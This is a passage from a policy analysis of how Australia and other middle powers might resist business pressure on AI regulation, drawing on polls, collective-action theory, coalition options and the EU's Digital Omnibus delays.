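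Political scientists call the attention voters give an issue its salience. Officials listen to business when salience is low, partly because they worry about where it will invest, but politicians turn to their voters when salience rises. The Blavatnik School's profile of Pepper Culpepper describes an experiment in which Americans and Britons read a short article about bank scandals. The Americans became much angrier at banks and more willing to see the state regulate them. A scandal can therefore weaken a company's position even if its investment plans don't change, which is roughly what happened to OpenAI in Australia.

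Australia's mining companies won a very public fight over the mining tax after persuading many Australians that it threatened their own jobs and savings. Their win doesn't clearly contradict Culpepper's theory, because public attention makes politicians listen to voters but doesn't determine what voters want. The companies won their most valuable concession in the last stage, when Julia Gillard and three companies settled the new terms in private. The theory explains those terms better than it explains the government's retreat.

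A government that expects a public fight therefore needs to know what voters think they would lose. Mining companies could point to wages in Queensland, but an AI developer campaigning against mandatory testing would have to persuade people that the test endangers them more than the untested model does. The polls suggest this would be hard.

### Why creators organise more easily than safety campaigners

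Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat much larger ones. Each member of a large group gains little from a campaign and gets the benefit whether or not they help, so most leave the work to others.

Creators are a fairly small group with a lot at stake. An author can name the book a developer copied, and the American settlement with Anthropic put a price on each title. Collecting societies already have staff, members and an income. Newspapers own copyright too, so some of the outlets reporting the dispute are also parties to it. When the Australian government reopened the question, the record industry's association could afford to commission an opinion poll. *Australians oppose copyright changes for AI training* (Laguilles, 2026) reports that 78% of 1,524 adults wanted to keep the rule that developers need permission,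 and 9% wanted to remove it.

A rule on reporting AI incidents might prevent a hospital from being hacked, but the patients it protected would never know it, so they wouldn't organize to support the rule. Coalitions for such protections form after somebody has been hurt or where parents fear for their children, as with Australia's laws on deepfakes and social media.

### What the polls can and can't tell a minister

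Australians have become more worried about AI. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) found that 64% thought the risks to society outweighed the benefits, up from 52% in 2024. By November the figure was 65%, according to Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026).

The result depends on how the question is worded. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) found the same worry among only 46% of respondents, although the campaign would benefit from a high number. Lowy asked people to choose between two answers, while the campaign probably allowed a neutral one. When the campaign did force a choice, 69% preferred strict rules to minimal ones.

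In Britain, CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports that 89% of people surveyed for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group that favours regulation, wanted an independent regulator. In a March 2026 poll paid for by the Internet Watch Foundation, which fights child abuse material online, four in five adults wanted compulsory testing for harms before AI products go on sale (Figueiredo, 2026, *AI-specific regulation backed by four in five UK adults, survey shows*).

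Polls tend to support their sponsors' positions. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reports that a poll for an American technology trade association found British voters in favour of AI-friendly copyright reform. A few months later, the Australian record companies' poll found the opposite in Australia. Both polls could be accurate, but neither sponsor would have been likely to publish an unfavourable result.

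Even genuine majority support for regulation may have little effect on policy. Hersey (2025) notes in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates* that the Ada Lovelace survey came out a day after the technology minister had effectively ruled out a general AI bill. Only 9% of Australians in the Safe AI Campaign's survey had heard of the AI Safety Institute. People who agree with a rule when a pollster describes it may never think about it again, so a minister can safely disappoint them. Culpepper's theory depends on voters who would punish a government for dropping the rule.

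### Unions, safety groups and companies that want rules

Organised groups can keep up the pressure when voters lose interest. Before the Australian treasurer's productivity roundtable in August 2025, the Australian Council of Trade Unions asked for compulsory agreements that would make employers consult their staff before introducing AI. Unions have members in marginal seats and long-standing ties to Labor, and their demand would have applied mostly to employers that can't move abroad. The government still chose in December to rely on existing law. Unions are less useful allies on frontier rules because they are more interested in how employers use AI than in how a laboratory in San Francisco tests it.

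Safety groups care about frontier rules but have few members. In a YouGov poll that the British campaign group ControlAI commissioned for *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 71% backed licensing and 74% wanted the AI Safety Institute to become a regulator. By the end of 2025, more than 100 MPs and peers had supported ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. No bill followed, so public and parliamentary support was not enough while ministers feared losing access to the models.

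Safety groups and creators are not natural allies either. The charity Good Ancestors proposed a copyright trade in Australia that makes sense to safety campaigners, who want training centres where a local regulator can inspect them, but many musicians saw it as giving up their property for somebody else's cause.

Some companies ask for regulation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's transparency law, in September 2025, shortly before the governor signed it. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so the law required little new from it and put the same duty on rivals. Such endorsements are useful to ministers elsewhere, because a company that has endorsed a duty in California can't easily threaten to leave Australia over a similar one. But companies usually endorse only what they already do, and Anthropic's support for safety rules did not stop it from pressing Australia on copyright.

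The companies that buy AI may be a more promising source of support. In a Tech Policy Design Institute survey of more than 2,300 Australians, 70% said they would use AI more if strong rules were in place (Lagonsin, 2026, *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide*). People often don't do what they tell pollsters they would, but a bank that wants its customers to trust an AI adviser has a commercial reason to want someone else to test it.

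### When rivals adopt the same rule

A domestic coalition can make it politically damaging for ministers to back down, but only the countries competing for the project can change the company's options abroad. In the invented data-centre example, home is 40 a year cheaper than the best foreign site, so a rule costing 50 sends the project abroad. If the foreign country adopts the same rule, home is again 40 cheaper and the company stays.

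The foreign government then has a reason to cheat. If it drops the rule, its site becomes 10 cheaper than the home site, and it wins a project worth 300 a year by giving up a rule worth 100. The home government can retaliate by dropping its own rule, which brings the project back. Both countries have then lost the rule, and the foreign government has gained nothing.

A government that foresees this retaliation is likely to keep its word only if the retaliation would come in time. A parliament may take a year to change a law, and in the meantime a company can sign a lease and start building. Once the data centre is built, retaliation won't move it. Agreements of this kind are therefore weakest when companies are building quickly, as they are now.

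Under the global minimum tax, other countries can collect the tax that a lax country doesn't, but they can't save the water or do the inspections that it skips. The nearest equivalent is for coalition members to refuse to buy computing services from data centres that fall below the standard. Members would also have to agree on what the standard measures. Otherwise they could undercut each other while technically complying, as banks and their supervisors did under Basel I.

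An agreement has a different use when countries require developers to test their models. The danger then is that a developer withholds a model, and it loses more by withholding it from several countries than from one. Australia, Britain, Canada and South Korea together have about 190 million people, less than half the EU's population, but developers would find them much harder to ignore than Australia alone. The four countries could also accept one another's test results. If a test costs £2 million and each country insists on its own, the developer pays £8 million per model, whereas one shared test costs £2 million and delays the launch only once.

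Countries already have part of what they need to test AI models together. In November 2024 the safety institutes of nine countries, including Australia, Britain, Canada, South Korea and the United States, formed an international network with the European Union. They have run joint tests to see whether different institutes get the same results from the same model. Institutes would need to get matching results before one country could rely on another's tests. But the network has no power over developers, and in late 2025 it dropped the word "safety" from its name. American membership gives it expertise but makes it an unlikely place to plan a rule that the US government opposes.

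A common rule also spreads the blame among the countries that adopt it. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI companies on the text their models process, argues that a "coalition of the willing" would be much harder to veto than a single country. It cites the EU, which passed its data protection law and the AI Act despite American opposition. The argument is reasonable for passing laws, but keeping them is harder because the American government can offer each member a separate deal, as it did with Canada and South Korea.

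### What cooperation would cost

The most ambitious proposal is for allied democracies to build a frontier model together. Anton Leicht, who doubts that middle powers can regulate the models from outside, estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years, rising by roughly $100 billion for every six months of delay. That averages $125 billion a year, about a sixth of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend in 2026.

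He doesn't expect the project to happen. He estimates that it would need around three million advanced Nvidia chips, which Washington could refuse to export, and American coding tools, which Washington could restrict. He can't think of a treasury that would borrow for a model with no clear customers. Britain, Japan and South Korea might well prefer their own arrangements with the United States, leaving Canada and part of Europe to start without them.

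Even a successful project would offset only one of the threats, by protecting its members if an American order cut off the models they use, as happened in June 2026. It would not help bring foreign data centres to Australia, and it might make safety regulation harder at home, because governments that had spent $500 billion on a developer would be reluctant to delay its launches.

Leicht more modestly suggests that middle powers build data centres quickly, rent them to American developers and demand in return that any model sold in the United States also be sold to them. The developers would then have a reason to lobby Washington on their hosts' behalf. The investment would thus give the host leverage, reversing the usual fear. The idea is untested, and a host that depends on a developer's lobbying may hesitate to regulate that developer.

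In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht gives a different reason for the lack of cooperation: most governments have not understood how much is at stake. His example is the Biden administration's plan to sort countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. The plan put EU members in different tiers, which could have wrecked joint European projects, yet the leaders affected made no serious public response. He adds that visits from AI executives often made European officials more suspicious, since the visitors had something to sell. He wrote the essay shortly after the Trump administration scrapped the plan in 2025. The suspension of June 2026 and the break-ins that followed have probably made leaders more attentive, but they have so far responded with more national measures than joint ones.

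Brookings wants Europe, Japan and South Korea to concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, railways and power grids, where they already have expertise and buyers care who controls the system. It expects this to cost several hundred billion dollars, far more than existing programmes provide. In February 2025 the EU talked of €20 billion for large AI computing centres, but the tender it opened in July 2026 offered up to €10 billion of public money.

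Purchasing is the most practical part of the plan. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, so a promise to spend a fixed share on members' systems would give suppliers customers without new borrowing. Access to the shared computing power and reserved contracts would depend on continued contributions, so a member that left would lose it immediately, which protects against cheating better than a declaration does. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had binding orders and one company responsible for delivery, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that produced standards but never a competitor to the American providers. Brookings doesn't discuss using the purchases to enforce safety, but a group of hospitals could require the same test before buying a model without needing a new law.

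CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) proposes a looser partnership. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and its supporters for the project included Amazon and Microsoft. The paper says middle powers avoid binding AI laws because the strongest firms are outside their jurisdiction and strict rules would fall more heavily on the smaller firms inside it. It recommends that the EU join these countries in a common approach to AI, while using European competition law to prevent a few firms from dominating. If buyers could choose among many adequate models, no single developer's threat to leave would matter much. This approach costs far less than building a model, but it depends on AI becoming a cheap and interchangeable product, which CERRE considers plausible but not guaranteed.

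Washington may object to any of these groupings. In August 2026 Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on AI supply chains, but could not establish whether the department had sent it. According to Brookings, the draft says countries can't combine membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese organisation, but the wording would also cover a coalition of democracies.

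### Does size protect the European Union?

The EU's experience suggests that a large market is not enough to resist business pressure. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would loosen data protection law and delay parts of the AI Act that apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers.

The AI part became law quickly. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, and it took effect on 27 July. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* sets out what changed:

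- The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.
- The duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, start on 2 August 2028, a year late.
- Machinery will follow its own safety rules instead of applying the Act directly.
- From December 2026 the EU bans AI systems that undress people in photographs or produce child sexual abuse material.

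*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amended Act, notes that the amending law did not roll back any rules already in force. The duties on developers of general-purpose models survived because they had applied since August 2025. Those duties are the closest European equivalent of Australia's six duties, and they fall on the companies with the most capital to move. The systems that got a reprieve are often sold or used by ordinary European businesses.

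The simplest of several competing explanations is that the technical standards were late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was meant to give companies the standards before the duties began. A recruitment firm can't easily show that its software meets a requirement if the relevant standard is unfinished. The Next Web's *Europe is dismantling its own rulebook to compete with America* calls the extension defensible for that reason, although it criticizes the general direction. Late standards explain the new dates well, but not the special treatment of machinery.

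Worry about growth explains more of the package. Former European Central Bank president Mario Draghi warned in 2024 that heavy regulation was holding Europe back, and the Council presented the new law as a step towards a more competitive Europe. *EU's AI Regulatory Pivot* (Fattahi, 2025) cites AI investment of €19 billion in Europe and $109 billion in the United States in 2024. This worry is close to Lindblom's idea that governments fear slow growth, but it isn't evidence that particular investors threatened to leave.

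There is little evidence for such threats. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which 16% of AI start-ups said they were considering halting AI development or moving abroad because of the EU AI Act. Considering a move does not commit a company to it, and moving would have helped only start-ups that also stopped selling in the EU, because the Act covers systems used there wherever their makers are based.

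Washington did apply pressure, but mostly over other laws. According to CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?*, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, made relief from steel and aluminium tariffs depend on changes to the EU's rules for dominant platforms and online content. The Omnibus changed neither law, and the day before publishing it the Commission opened three investigations into cloud services under one of them. The package therefore gave Lutnick little of what he wanted, and he said it did not go far enough.

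*The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, blames American companies as well as their government. It reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels grew by a third in two years, to €151 million a year, and argues that the largest American providers gain most from the delay. They may, but European companies lobbied too. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and the French developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Poland and Denmark also wanted looser rules.

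Late standards and worry about European competitiveness best explain the outcome, with lobbying helping to turn a short technical delay into a broader revision. The EU's size made it expensive for a developer to leave, and the frontier duties remain. But a large market also contains many domestic companies that dislike a rule, and its size doesn't protect the rule from their opposition.

The same law also illustrates Culpepper's theory. After Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, generated sexual images of real people, public outcry led legislators to add a ban. But few voters follow the deadlines for recruitment software, and legislators postponed those by 16 months.

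### Matching the coalition to the threat

| Threat | Why it works | Who could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Building the data centre elsewhere | A rival site costs almost the same | The countries bidding for the project, if undercutting has a quick penalty |
| Withholding or delaying a product | One country is a small market | Countries that share one test and accept each other's results |
| Tariffs from Washington | Exporters depend on American customers | A trading bloc that can retaliate |
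| An American order cutting off models | No other supplier is as good | Governments that buy together from alternative suppliers |
| A public campaign against a rule | Voters fear for their own jobs | Unions and local businesses that support the rule before the campaign starts |
| Weakening a rule during drafting | Few voters are watching | Unions, safety groups and parliamentary committees that read the drafts |

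Tariffs are the hardest threat for a mid-sized democracy to answer. The EU has a legal instrument for retaliating against economic coercion, but Australia and Canada would have to retaliate alone against a much larger economy. Helping exporters find other customers takes years, which is too slow to help a minister facing an immediate ultimatum.

The threat in the last row is the easiest to counter, and Australia's six duties face it next. Opponents of a strong duty will have lawyers working on definitions and deadlines. Safety groups have fewer lawyers, and unions focus mostly on workplaces. Hospitals and banks that buy frontier models would be valuable allies because they have legal staff, would benefit directly from independent tests and incident reports, and nobody can credibly accuse them of wanting to drive investment away.
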